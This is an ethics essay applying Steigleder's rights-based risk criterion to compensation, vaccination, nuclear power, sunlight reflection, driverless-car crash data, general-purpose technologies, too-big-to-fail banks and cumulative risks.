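Compensation matters a great deal in Endörfer's argument, because on the ex post view a promise of full payment can make a forbidden practice permissible. Jeb can veto air travel if he will lose his arm and receive nothing, but not if the airlines will fully compensate him. By Robert Nozick's definition, compensation is full if it leaves the victim no worse off than they would have been without the harmful act.

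Even on this view, compensation has limits. Endörfer imagines people who aim a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at strangers' legs, pull the trigger once and pay for any injuries. Their conduct is wrong however much they pay, because people can reject the conduct itself and not only its results. Compensation can also cost too much. If a practice injures 100,000 people and each needs $500,000, the total is $50 billion. If only a million people benefit, each would have to pay $50,000, and even they might prefer a ban.

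Steigleder is more sceptical, and thinks full compensation is realistic only for damage to property, and not even for all of that, since nobody can replace a family memento. On this view, $500,000 may give Jeb a good income and the best available prosthesis, but he has still lost an arm. Payment alone therefore cannot justify a serious R-risk. A factory that poisons its workers when it could install filters fails the necessity condition, however much it pays their families.

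Whether a practice meets the each-person condition can still depend on the help victims receive. Suppose a technology removes a yearly risk of blindness of 3 in 100,000 and adds a risk of 4 in 100,000 of losing a hand. For a labourer without insurance, who would also lose job and home, losing a hand might be as bad as going blind, in which case the technology makes that labourer less safe. If surgery, retraining and a pension make losing a hand half as bad as blindness, the added risk is equivalent to a 2 in 100,000 risk of blindness, and the labourer is better protected overall. The help matters here because it reduces the harm, not because helping victims makes it permissible to harm them.

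### Deaths and other losses that nobody can make good

A person who has died cannot be compensated, and Endörfer accepts that the ex post view is very demanding in such cases. On this view, air travel over Jeb's farm is impermissible if falling debris would kill him and passengers would lose nothing comparable by giving up their flights. Endörfer suggests that people should perhaps not route aircraft over homes, set speed limits that are almost certain to cause deaths, or permit building work without enough precautions to prevent expected deaths. These demands are reasonable where a safer route or a slower speed is available, but they go too far as a general rule, because even a slow and well-run road network will eventually kill someone.

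Under Steigleder's criterion, a practice that kills people can be permissible if it also protects each of them from a greater danger. Someone dying of the vaccine may truthfully say, "I would have lived without it." The authorities can answer this complaint, but only if the disease threatened this person far more than the vaccine did, they knew of no safer way to prevent it, and they had made a reasonable effort to find out who was at special risk. If they had ignored a safer vaccine, pointing to the 100,000 people saved would not answer the complaint, since the safer vaccine would have saved them too.

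This answer justifies the decision to vaccinate, but the authorities still have obligations. They owe a dying person treatment and care, and the children of the dead an income. This income meets the children's own needs and should not depend on proof that a doctor made a mistake. If a fund pays for every death, a rise from ten deaths in ten million to fifty will show up in the claims. The authorities owe the next recipients an investigation into the cause, and must stop using the vaccine if they discover a safer way to prevent the disease.

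## Three technologies tested against the criterion

The examples so far have mostly used invented figures, which make it easy to see which condition a practice fails. For real technologies, people dispute both the figures and what would happen without the technology. Nuclear power, sunlight reflection and driverless cars could each avert serious dangers, and each endangers people who never agreed to it. The necessity condition is the hardest for nuclear power to meet, and the each-person condition is the hardest for sunlight reflection. A company running driverless cars may not need the criterion at all, because careful driving imposes only A-risks.

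### Whether the world needs nuclear power

Steigleder's 2026 chapter defends nuclear power only conditionally. The criterion may permit nuclear power's R-risks if the world needs an energy transition to avoid a climate catastrophe, and if a functioning, decarbonised and global transition probably cannot succeed without massive use of nuclear energy.

The first "if" is fairly secure. Steigleder and Heeger explain in *Climate Change and Energy Ethics* (2024) that much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Cutting emissions therefore slows the warming but doesn't stop it until emissions reach net zero. Nobody knows how warm it must get before changes such as the melting of ice sheets start to reinforce themselves. The second "if" is much harder to establish, and Steigleder and Heeger leave it open.

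Nuclear power must also avert a greater risk than it imposes, and people disagree to a remarkable degree about how dangerous it is. Steigleder and Heeger describe one camp that thinks the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 have killed or will kill hundreds of thousands of people. The other camp counts 62 known deaths from Chernobyl and none directly from the reactors at Fukushima, although the evacuation there did kill people. Nuclear power stations have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity since the 1950s, so the lower count comes to

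62 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.0006 deaths per terawatt-hour,

while half a million deaths would come to 5. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all through air pollution, and gas about 3. Replacing coal with nuclear power therefore saves lives whichever camp is right, even before anyone counts the effect on the climate. Wind and solar power cause well under one death per terawatt-hour. Compared with them, nuclear power is at best about equally safe, and on the higher count it is much more dangerous.

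More reactors in more countries could also make it easier to build nuclear weapons, a danger that past accidents don't reflect. If this raised the yearly chance of a war that killed 50 million people by one in 10,000, it would add 5,000 expected deaths a year, the same number as generating 200 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal. Nobody can estimate that increase with any confidence. Steigleder and Heeger are right that precaution doesn't clearly favor either choice here, since a catastrophe is possible with or without nuclear power.

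The paper's case for necessity starts from energy density, the amount of energy in a kilogram or cubic metre of fuel, and power density, the rate at which a source supplies energy per square metre of land. Fossil fuels and nuclear energy do well on both measures. Wind and sunlight are thinly spread, so collecting them takes a lot of land and material. The paper cites a calculation by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil about supplying a quarter of the world's electricity from wind by 2030. The turbines would need about 450 million tonnes of steel, and making it would take fossil fuel equivalent to more than 600 million tonnes of coal. The turbines would run for decades, and their steel would take only about a month's worth of the world's current coal use, which is more than eight billion tonnes a year.

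The argument about poor countries is stronger. Coal, oil and gas are a proven way out of poverty, as China's recent history shows. A poor government may reasonably expect to save more lives by burning them than its emissions endanger, and a richer country can protect itself better against storms and droughts. But if every poor country does this, the result is a catastrophe for all of them. If renewable energy cannot meet the world's needs in time, or poor countries cannot develop with it or pay for it, the world needs another dense, low-carbon source, and Steigleder and Heeger see only one candidate.

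Opponents reply that nuclear power would not do the job. They argue that

- emissions from mining and processing will rise as high-grade uranium runs out, until nuclear power is no better for the climate than gas;
- there may be too little uranium for a long-term strategy;
- reactors are too unreliable to fill the gaps left by wind and sun;
- reactors take too long to plan and build;
- they cost too much; and
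- they are technically too demanding for poor countries.

If these objections are correct, reactors would do too little to prevent a climate catastrophe, which counts against nuclear power even if no reactor ever has another accident. Supporters answer that breeder reactors could reuse spent fuel and that standard designs would lower costs. Few such reactors exist, so they are weak evidence about what countries can achieve in the next fifteen years.

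The dispute often treats nuclear power and renewables as rivals, although a country can build both. Suppose a country gets 100 terawatt-hours a year from coal, which kills 2,500 people a year at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. Solar and wind power could replace 80 percent of the coal after six years, but not the rest. Reactors could replace all of it, but only after fifteen years. Ignoring the much smaller number of deaths from the new power sources, the results over thirty years are:

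| Programme | Deaths from coal over thirty years |
|---|---|
| Reactors only | 15 × 2,500 = 37,500 |
| Solar and wind only | 6 × 2,500 + 24 × 500 = 27,000 |
| Solar and wind, with reactors for the rest | 6 × 2,500 + 9 × 500 = 19,500 |

Here nuclear power is necessary, but only for a fifth of the supply. If better storage allowed solar and wind to replace that fifth by the fifteenth year, the country would need no reactors. The studies that the working paper cites against relying on renewables alone appeared mostly between 2015 and 2020, and solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since. Necessity is therefore harder to show for a sunny country, or one with plenty of hydropower, than for a crowded northern one. It is also hard to show if only electricity is counted. But making materials such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia causes 31 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, according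 to the paper, and replacing fossil fuels there would take a lot of additional clean power.

Running an existing reactor is easier to defend than building a new one. Germany decided to close its reactors while it still had many coal plants. Critics say that fine particles from the extra coal power caused thousands of premature deaths. If they are right, Germany could have protected people better by closing the coal plants first.

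People who live near a reactor bear most of the danger of an accident. If the reactor replaces a coal plant in the same town, they probably become safer, because they no longer breathe the coal fumes. If it is built in a region with clean air to supply a distant city, they gain much less, and the operator may have to improve their protection in other ways. That protection should include a plan for moving frail people safely or sheltering them where they are, because the evacuation at Fukushima killed people.

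Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long, someone who lives above a nuclear waste store in 500 years may still benefit from the coal that nobody burned. This makes nuclear waste easier to justify to future people than the waste that leaks from the factory after 300 years, but only if the reactors replaced fossil fuels. If wind and solar power could have replaced fossil fuels equally well, future people would have had the same climate without the nuclear waste, so the strength of their complaint also depends on the necessity condition.

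### Sunlight reflection and the regions that could lose

Some scientists study ways to cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. The best-known proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray fine particles high into the atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. This could lower temperatures much faster than emission cuts can, but it would not remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, and it would also alter rainfall. If the spraying stopped suddenly after several decades, the suppressed warming would return quickly.

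Supporters usually defend it as the lesser evil, assuming that no moral constraint forbids it. Morrow (2014), in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?*, tests this assumption against two constraints. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that harming people is harder to justify than allowing them to be harmed. The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm someone intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than one they merely foresee.

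Morrow argues that sunlight reflection conflicts with the doctrine of doing and allowing. The paper's title compares it to starting a flood to put out a fire. The flood would endanger people whom the fire might never have reached, and spraying particles could similarly bring drought to a region that warming would have spared.

Smith (2014), in *Redirecting Threats, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, and the Special Wrongness*, replies that sunlight reflection is better described as redirecting an existing threat, which on Morrow's own view does not count as doing harm. But Smith thinks that redirecting a threat also needs an especially strong justification, whether or not our present emissions count as doing harm. Smith and Morrow therefore disagree more about how to describe sunlight reflection than about how strong its justification must be. The description hardly matters for Steigleder's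 criterion. A city that floods a valley every spring only redirects the water, but the practice still fails the each-person condition.

The doctrine of double effect is less of an obstacle, because nobody would spray particles in order to cause a drought. The philosopher Christopher Preston has used it to argue that climate engineers might be less culpable than people who keep emitting greenhouse gases. *Calculating the Incalculable* objects that his argument requires measuring climate harms and separating their causes, and that he says little about who would suffer them. The difficulty of separating causes also affects compensation, because if a monsoon fails in the tenth year of spraying, farmers may be unable to prove that the spraying was responsible.

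Climate models give some idea of who might be harmed by solar geoengineering. In 2019 Peter Irvine and colleagues simulated a programme that halves the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Changes in water availability and extreme rainfall became worse on less than 0.4 percent of ice-free land. If the world's eight billion people were spread evenly over all ice-free land, fewer than 32 million would live in the affected areas. The simulation used an idealised form of cooling, and a real programme could distribute its effects less evenly. Colin Carlson and colleagues reported in 2022 that cooling could also move malaria risk between regions, because malaria spreads best at around 25°C and extreme heat would otherwise suppress it in some places.

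Those 32 million people would not necessarily be less safe. The each-person condition concerns overall protection, and a farmer who loses some rain may gain more from cooler summers and weaker storms. Some people elsewhere could still lose, for example because they depend on food from a region that becomes drier. Most of those who lose would presumably need only a better water supply, cheaper food or medicine, but someone would have to guarantee this help for as long as the spraying lasted. No existing institution could promise it to people in every country for several decades.

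The result also depends on who does the spraying. Suppose drought in a poor region would kill 100 people a year without man-made warming, 300 with warming, and 200 with both warming and sunlight reflection. A group of small island states that have emitted almost nothing could say that they reduced the danger from 300 deaths a year to 200. The largest emitters could not, because their baseline should exclude the extra danger they helped to create. They would have reduced a harm they were causing, which is better than doing nothing, but the region would still be less safe than it ought to be.

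Sunlight reflection also has difficulty meeting the necessity condition, because cutting emissions removes the cause of the danger and carries less risk. However, emission cuts cannot cool the planet within a few years. If dangerous warming were already close, a temporary programme might be the only way to prevent it, provided that emissions fell rapidly at the same time. *The Ethics of Climate Engineering* (Svoboda, 2017) treats the subject as one of non-ideal justice, which concerns what people should do when others have failed in their duties. This is the right approach, because a world that had cut its emissions in time would have little reason to consider spraying. Past neglect need not make a temporary programme wrong, but the countries responsible for that neglect should bear the programme's costs.

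Appealing to catastrophe does not remove the difficulty, because suddenly ending a spraying programme that had hidden several degrees of warming could be catastrophic too. Precautionary principles designed especially for possible catastrophes therefore give as little guidance here as precaution does for nuclear power. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) discuss such principles in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* and argue that climate ethics needs to go beyond them. Governments also cannot treat decades of spraying as an emergency rescue.

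Research is easier to justify, since computer models endanger nobody and an experiment with a few kilograms of particles has almost no effect on the climate. It is also the only way to find out who would lose. Governments have been divided about it. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would ban such experiments, after an American start-up had released balloons there. In 2024, Harvard University abandoned a planned balloon experiment, and the United Nations Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up an expert group on the subject. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Research can identify the people who need protection, but governments would still have to protect them before anyone could meet the each-person condition.

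### Official standards for driverless cars

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the German transport minister, proposed rules for automated driving in its *Report* (2017). It says automated systems should be licensed only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers, a condition it calls a "positive balance of risks". iMOVE, an Australian research centre, goes further in its summary and presents automated driving as an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents.

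The balance of risks can be positive even when some people are in more danger than before. Suppose driverless cars cut deaths in a city from 100 to 50 a year, but deaths among cyclists rise from 5 to 8. The balance is clearly positive, but people who cycle everywhere are less safe. The German commission also says that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, but this rule is about unavoidable accidents, not how risk is distributed over a year.

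In 2020, experts advising the European Commission closed this gap in their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which says that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, should face a greater risk of harm than under a benchmark based on conventional driving. This is close to Steigleder's each-person condition but not identical. Pedestrians as a group could become safer even if the cars were worse at recognising small children or people in wheelchairs. Conversely, someone who cycles on Sundays and drives all week might be safer overall even if cycling became more dangerous.

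### Crashes by type of road user

The most useful data come from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by company researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. The researchers built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage for the same places, vehicle types and road types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury, and the study found no significant increase in any of eleven crash types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the reductions as 92 percent for pedestrian crashes and 82 percent for both cyclist and motorcycle crashes.

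Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes with injuries, whoever was at fault.

| Road user | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

An independent study is less conclusive about these groups. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report far smaller bumps than human drivers do, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On this measure, Waymo crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. But the sample contained only one crash with a pedestrian, one with a motorcyclist and three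 with cyclists. Human drivers would have had about two and a half crashes with cyclists over the same distance, which gives a ratio of 1.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The true risk to cyclists could therefore have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the human rate.

A regulator with only that study could not have said whether cyclists were safer. Waymo's larger figures are much better evidence that they are, despite the company's interest in the result, because other researchers can check them against public crash reports. The two comparisons also count different things. Waymo's covers injuries and allows for the many human crashes that nobody reports, while the independent one may exaggerate the danger to cyclists because companies must report even very slight contact with them.

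Some of the apparent benefit arises because driverless cars often travel empty. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal crash reports from all operators with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among fairly severe crashes, someone was hurt in 65.6 percent of those involving human drivers and 28.1 percent of those involving driverless cars, but the figure for driverless cars with people inside was 43.8 percent. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. An empty car is a real benefit to the city, since it has no passenger to injure, but its emptiness does not show how well the car would protect a passenger and cannot explain the lower number of crashes with pedestrians.

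Another worry is that driverless cars shift danger to the people behind them, for example by braking abruptly. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas human drivers do both equally often. Jang saw no sign that unusual stopping explained the imbalance. However, Waymo's reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes is one of its smallest, with 88 where the benchmark predicts 169.

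No study can yet show reliably whether driverless cars reduce deaths. Human drivers in the independent study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in only about six over 271.3 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The evidence also comes from cities with little snow and largely excludes motorways.

### A careful driver and a company with a fleet

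Steigleder counts the accident risks of careful driving as A-risks, which a driver may impose even if doing so prevents no greater risk. If the accident risks of a company's fleet were also A-risks, the company would only have to control them sufficiently and would not have to meet the criterion.

Sufficient control cannot simply mean doing better than the average driver. As Teoh and colleagues note, the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, who impose R-risks. Streetsblog USA (2026) likewise considers the human standard far too low. Suppose such drivers account for a tenth of the miles and 60 percent of the injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so careful drivers would have

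3.77 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.68.

A driverless car that only halved the average rate would fall short of this standard, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would easily meet it. The real figure is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo cites insurance data in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, so its results are unlikely to be due mainly to old cars in the comparison.

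The number of miles is harder to judge. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles and, at Waymo's rate, can expect 0.4 injury crashes. Waymo's cars have been involved in about 180 over 271.3 million miles. A careful driver can reasonably hope never to hurt anyone, but a large fleet operator knows that its cars will be involved in crashes that injure people. By itself this doesn't turn an A-risk into an R-risk, since a city that allows careful driving knows the same about its drivers as a group. Steigleder still permits careful driving because it greatly widens what people can do and doesn't disadvantage any group identifiable beforehand.

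Both reasons apply to a fleet, with some changes. A company has no life of its own to lead, so the first reason has to rest on its passengers. It is strong for a blind person and weaker for someone who could just as easily take an ordinary taxi. The second reason makes the results for each type of road user especially important. If the cars were worse than careful drivers at noticing cyclists, allowing them to operate would disadvantage a group identifiable in advance, and the company could no longer claim to impose only A-risks.

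Fleets also create a danger that individual drivers do not, because a faulty software update could make thousands of cars misread the same kind of crossing on the same morning. Steigleder counts dangers to so many people at once as R-risks, even if they seem controllable. A company can reduce this danger by sending each update to a few cars first and by keeping the ability to stop the whole fleet. It seems best to treat the everyday accident risk of a well-tested fleet as an A-risk, and the risk of a simultaneous failure as an R-risk that has to meet the criterion.

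On present figures, Waymo has a good case for meeting the criterion. Its cars prevent far more injuries than they cause, and other safety technology would not achieve as much on the same journeys. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one in front. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. Lower speed limits and better bus services could prevent more, but a city can have these as well as Waymo's cars.

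Teoh and colleagues point out that more traffic could reduce the benefit. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, a driverless taxi would have to travel more than five and a half times as far as the human driver it replaces before it caused more of them. But a ride that replaces a walk or a bus journey removes no car journey, so it adds a small danger for pedestrians along the route. A city therefore needs to know which journeys the taxis replace, as well as how often they crash.

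These conclusions apply to only one company, and one fleet's good record does not show that another is safe. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian along the road in 2023. Most other operators publish little or nothing about their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates per mile. Because the burden of argument falls on the agent, a regulator should require mileage figures from such a company before allowing it to expand.

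## Judging a technology with many uses

Nuclear power, sunlight reflection and driverless cars each have one main purpose, so a regulator knows roughly which dangers to compare. Electricity has many uses and no main one. It powers incubators, refrigerators, slot machines and electric fences, which have different dangers and benefit different people. Before applying the criterion to electricity, someone has to decide which uses to count, and whether to judge electricity as a whole or each use separately.

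### What makes a technology general-purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, argue that a few technologies drive growth across whole economies. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, and AI models are a more recent candidate. Such technologies have three features:

- Many industries use them.
- They keep improving over a long period.
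- Each improvement makes it more worthwhile for users to develop inventions of their own, and those inventions make further improvement more worthwhile.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the installed horsepower in the United States around 1900 and over 80 percent by 1930. They saved energy, but their larger benefit was that they let owners redesign whole factories. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand close to it. With electric motors, owners could put each machine wherever the work required. The companies that made the motors could hardly have calculated this benefit in advance.

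These features make the criterion hard to apply. Nobody can list all the uses, because many of them depend on later inventions. As Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out, few people would once have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a task for a computer. Also, most of the people affected are not users in the ordinary sense. Someone who has never owned a computer can lose access to their savings when their bank's computers fail.

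The dangers a technology averts and the dangers it imposes also often come from different uses. Suppose a new type of battery has three:

| Use | Deaths averted a year | Deaths caused a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital equipment | 1,000 | 10 |
| Emergency radios | 300 | 5 |
| Toys | 0 | 85 |
| Total | 1,300 | 100 |

The battery as a whole easily meets the greater-risk condition. But the toys cause most of the deaths and prevent none, so a toy company should not be able to defend them by citing the battery's use in hospitals.

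The company might reply that toy sales make hospital batteries cheaper. This can be a serious argument, because high volumes helped cut the price of computer memory from over four dollars per kilobit in the early 1970s to less than one cent about twenty years later. If hospitals could afford only 90 percent as many batteries without the toys, they would save 100 fewer people a year, which is more than the 85 the toys kill. Even then, the toys would probably fail the necessity condition, since the government could subsidise hospital batteries instead.

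### The technology, its release and its uses

A regulator can judge a technology as a whole, a particular way of releasing it, or a single use. Gene editing as a whole, for example, may well avert greater risks than it imposes, because it can help to cure diseases. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) describes gene-editing kits that cost about $200 and enthusiasts who expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. The benefits of gene editing as a whole do not by themselves justify a company selling these kits to anyone who wants one, or a particular hobbyist altering a virus in a kitchen.

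Whether to judge a technology as a whole or use by use depends on which risks people can separate in practice. If a government can stop people from putting batteries in toys while allowing their other uses, it should judge the toys on their own. If nobody can control what buyers do with gene-editing kits at home, the seller has to count misuse among the risks of selling them. If registered laboratories would produce almost all the medical advances anyway, those advances justify supplying the laboratories, but selling to everyone else needs its own justification. Each additional step must meet the greater-risk condition, as in the comparison of the two water treatments.

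Another disadvantage of judging only the whole technology is that, as Parson observes, people often use a single name, such as "nanotechnology", for activities with very different risks. Legislators who regulate by that name may restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. But judging each use only on its own can also mislead, because some dangers arise from many uses together.

### Financial markets and very large banks

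Under Steigleder's distinction between a practice and the actions within it, financial markets may impose only the R-risks that come with serving the economy. A bank cannot justify a dangerous trade by arguing that the economy needs banks. Steigleder's *Financial Risks* (2013) derives three tests from this limit. Financial institutions and products must not endanger the stability of the financial system, and they must not damage the financial systems of other countries. A product that imposes R-risks is also impermissible unless someone can prove, or at least make plausible, that it is useful to the economy as a whole, though passing this test alone does not make it permissible.

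The same product may be justified in one use but not in another. A credit default swap is a contract that pays the buyer if a borrower fails to repay a debt. Suppose a company owes $100 million and its lenders buy swaps for that amount. If the company defaults, the seller of the swaps bears the $100 million loss instead of the lenders. But if traders who have lent the company nothing buy swaps for another $900 million, a default requires the seller to pay $1 billion. The seller may then go bankrupt, which endangers everyone who depends on it. Steigleder reports that Simone Heinemann, who has written on the ethics of financial risks, would prohibit uses that create new risks in this way. Heinemann also supports a proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl for an agency that would license such products and their uses.

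Vandad Sohrabi's chapter in *Rights-Based Ethics* uses Steigleder's theory to judge banks that are "too big to fail", meaning that their uncontrolled collapse would presumably cost the economy more than a rescue. Sohrabi identifies three functions that a society cannot do without:

- Banks create credit and money. In the European Union, commercial banks create about 90 percent of the money in circulation by making loans.
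- They decide who receives credit. A loan for a new factory can increase production, while a loan for an existing house may only help to push up house prices.
- They look after people's savings.

These functions protect people's rights because people need jobs and secure savings. According to Sohrabi, governments rescue banks to preserve these functions, since a bank's size and complexity are not worth preserving in themselves.

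Many of the risks banks took before the 2008 financial crisis had little to do with these functions. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers, which had assets of around $600 billion, bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. It also bought property for its own account and had to borrow billions of dollars every day to keep operating. As house prices rose, lenders became less careful, and a California farm worker with an income of $14,000 received a loan for the full price of a $724,000 house. Lehman collapsed in September 2008, and millions of people lost their jobs and savings in the wider crisis.

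The expectation of a rescue encourages such risks. Suppose a bank whose owners have invested $20 billion makes a bet with a 90 percent chance of gaining $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing $150 billion. For society as a whole, the expected result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −$6 billion.

The owners can lose only their own $20 billion, so their expected result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +$7 billion.

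The owners profit from the bet because taxpayers or creditors would bear the other $130 billion of the loss. People can have savings accounts and business loans without such bets.

Sohrabi proposes three conditions for institutions that endanger people's rights. The risk must belong to a working practice that protects rights in the long term, it should not systematically disadvantage any group, and the people affected should be able to accept or reject it. An institution must meet the first condition and at least one of the others. Sohrabi concludes that too-big-to-fail banks meet none of these conditions, because there is strong evidence that banks above a certain size hold back growth, the financial crisis hit economically vulnerable people hardest, and nobody asked the people affected whether they accepted the risk.

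The failure of the first condition alone would support this conclusion. But Sohrabi's test is looser than Steigleder's in one respect, because it doesn't separately require that no safer means be available. A huge bank could promote growth and spread its risks evenly, but the necessity condition would exclude it if several smaller banks could do the same work more safely. Smaller banks are not always safer, however. Thousands of them failed in the United States in the early 1930s, and banks that hold similar assets can collapse together whatever their size.

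Sohrabi's main remedy, which also addresses this problem, is to make all banks finance 20 to 30 percent of their assets with their owners' money, and the largest banks even more. If its assets lost 5 percent of their value, a bank with 4 percent would become insolvent, while a bank with 25 percent would easily survive, and its owners would have more to lose from a reckless bet. Steigleder also recommends higher requirements, but warns that firms may avoid rules for banks by doing the same business under another name. He suggests applying as many rules as possible to every financial institution and licensing each type of activity separately.

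Rescuing a bank may be right even if the bank should never have become so large. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, with up to 200 billion francs of support from the central bank and 9 billion in government guarantees. The sale may well have been the only way to avert a much greater danger at the time, but it created a bank whose assets were nearly twice Switzerland's annual economic output. The authorities still have to remove the cause of the danger, as with other emergencies that people bring on themselves.

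### When many small contributions do harm

Judging each use separately can miss what Steigleder calls cumulative risks, in which each contribution is too small to matter but together they do serious harm. Suppose a city of two million people has a million cars, and their exhaust kills 200 residents a year. Each resident faces a yearly risk of death from exhaust of 10 in 100,000. A driver who gives up one car lowers this risk by about one in ten billion, too little for anyone to notice.

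Even so, an average car accounts for 0.0002 expected deaths a year, or 0.01 over fifty years, so drivers have a moral reason to choose cleaner cars. But a driver who pays for a filter still breathes everyone else's exhaust, so the state has to require filters on all cars. If the filters remove 90 percent of the harm, deaths fall to 20 a year and people can still drive. Steigleder thinks banning cars altogether would presumably restrict people more than necessary.

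Rules for each use may not be enough if total use grows. If the city later had five times as many cars, the exhaust would kill 100 people a year despite the filters. Improving a technology can increase its use. Parson notes that when cars use less fuel, people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saved. Governments therefore have to track the total harm and tighten the rules when it rises.

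Carbon dioxide raises the same problem on a larger scale. Emissions anywhere warm the whole planet, all the world's road traffic produces only part of them, and no single government can control the total. Climate change is also what Steigleder calls a systemic risk, meaning that a system people's lives depend on may be damaged or destroyed by processes within it. Financial markets, legal systems and the power supply face systemic risks too. The damage spreads through connections between the system's parts and often reinforces itself.

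A simple power network shows how this can happen. Suppose ten lines each carry 100 megawatts and can carry at most 110. If one line fails, the other nine have to carry

1,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 111 megawatts each,

so they all shut down as well. Each line's operator may have excellent evidence that the line almost never fails. The danger comes from how little spare capacity the network has, which no household and no single operator can change. If every line could carry 115 megawatts, the network would survive the loss of one line, though not of two. Someone has to set a standard for the whole network, and has to study the whole network to find the right one.

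General-purpose technologies can connect activities that seem unrelated. Chips became cheap partly because manufacturers could use the same standard components in clocks, computers and many other products. If a widely used component has a hidden flaw, hospitals, banks and power stations may all fail at once.

Steigleder asks for special caution where such a failure would be catastrophic. One good reason is that the assistance condition may become impossible to meet. Ninety-nine people can help one who loses their savings, but if the whole financial system collapses, the people who were supposed to help are in trouble too. A society also cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster it may not recover from. Caution requires it to pay for spare capacity that will usually turn out to be unnecessary, but not to give up electricity, since that would itself be a catastrophe.

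### Too early to know and too late to change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. Early on, when a technology is easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of them would cause.

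The dilemma is especially severe for general-purpose technologies because their benefits may be as hard to see early on as their harms. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, an economic study of such technologies, presents a model in which output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first, because a new technology needs many other investments before its benefits appear. By the time the benefits are obvious, people have rebuilt factories, homes and hospitals around the technology.

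Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can correct cheaply and quickly. He advised societies to keep several options open, proceed in small steps and avoid relying on a few huge installations that take decades to build. This is good advice, although small installations may be less efficient and a cautious start may delay benefits. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge did not explain who counts as affected or how those people could gain any real influence. The each-person condition helps with the first problem because it includes everyone whose protection changes, but it does not give them any influence.

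Parson argues that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. A new technology may cause harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory emits a well-known poison. Aviation and nuclear power carried less familiar dangers, but relatively few organisations ran them, so regulators could insist on several layers of protection. Control is hardest when harm depends on how large numbers of people choose to use a versatile technology. Parson recommends asking early how people might want to use it, and adopting controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn.

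### Who has to provide the evidence

The history of leaded petrol suggests that people sometimes partly create the dilemma themselves. In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting fuel too early. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), report that an American chemistry professor warned in 1922 of a serious threat to public health. When the head of the Public Health Service asked whether the company had considered the danger, its chief chemist replied that it had given the matter serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". By 1925 about a dozen workers who made the compound had died. An alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts considered it cleaner, so leaded petrol would have failed the necessity condition from the start.

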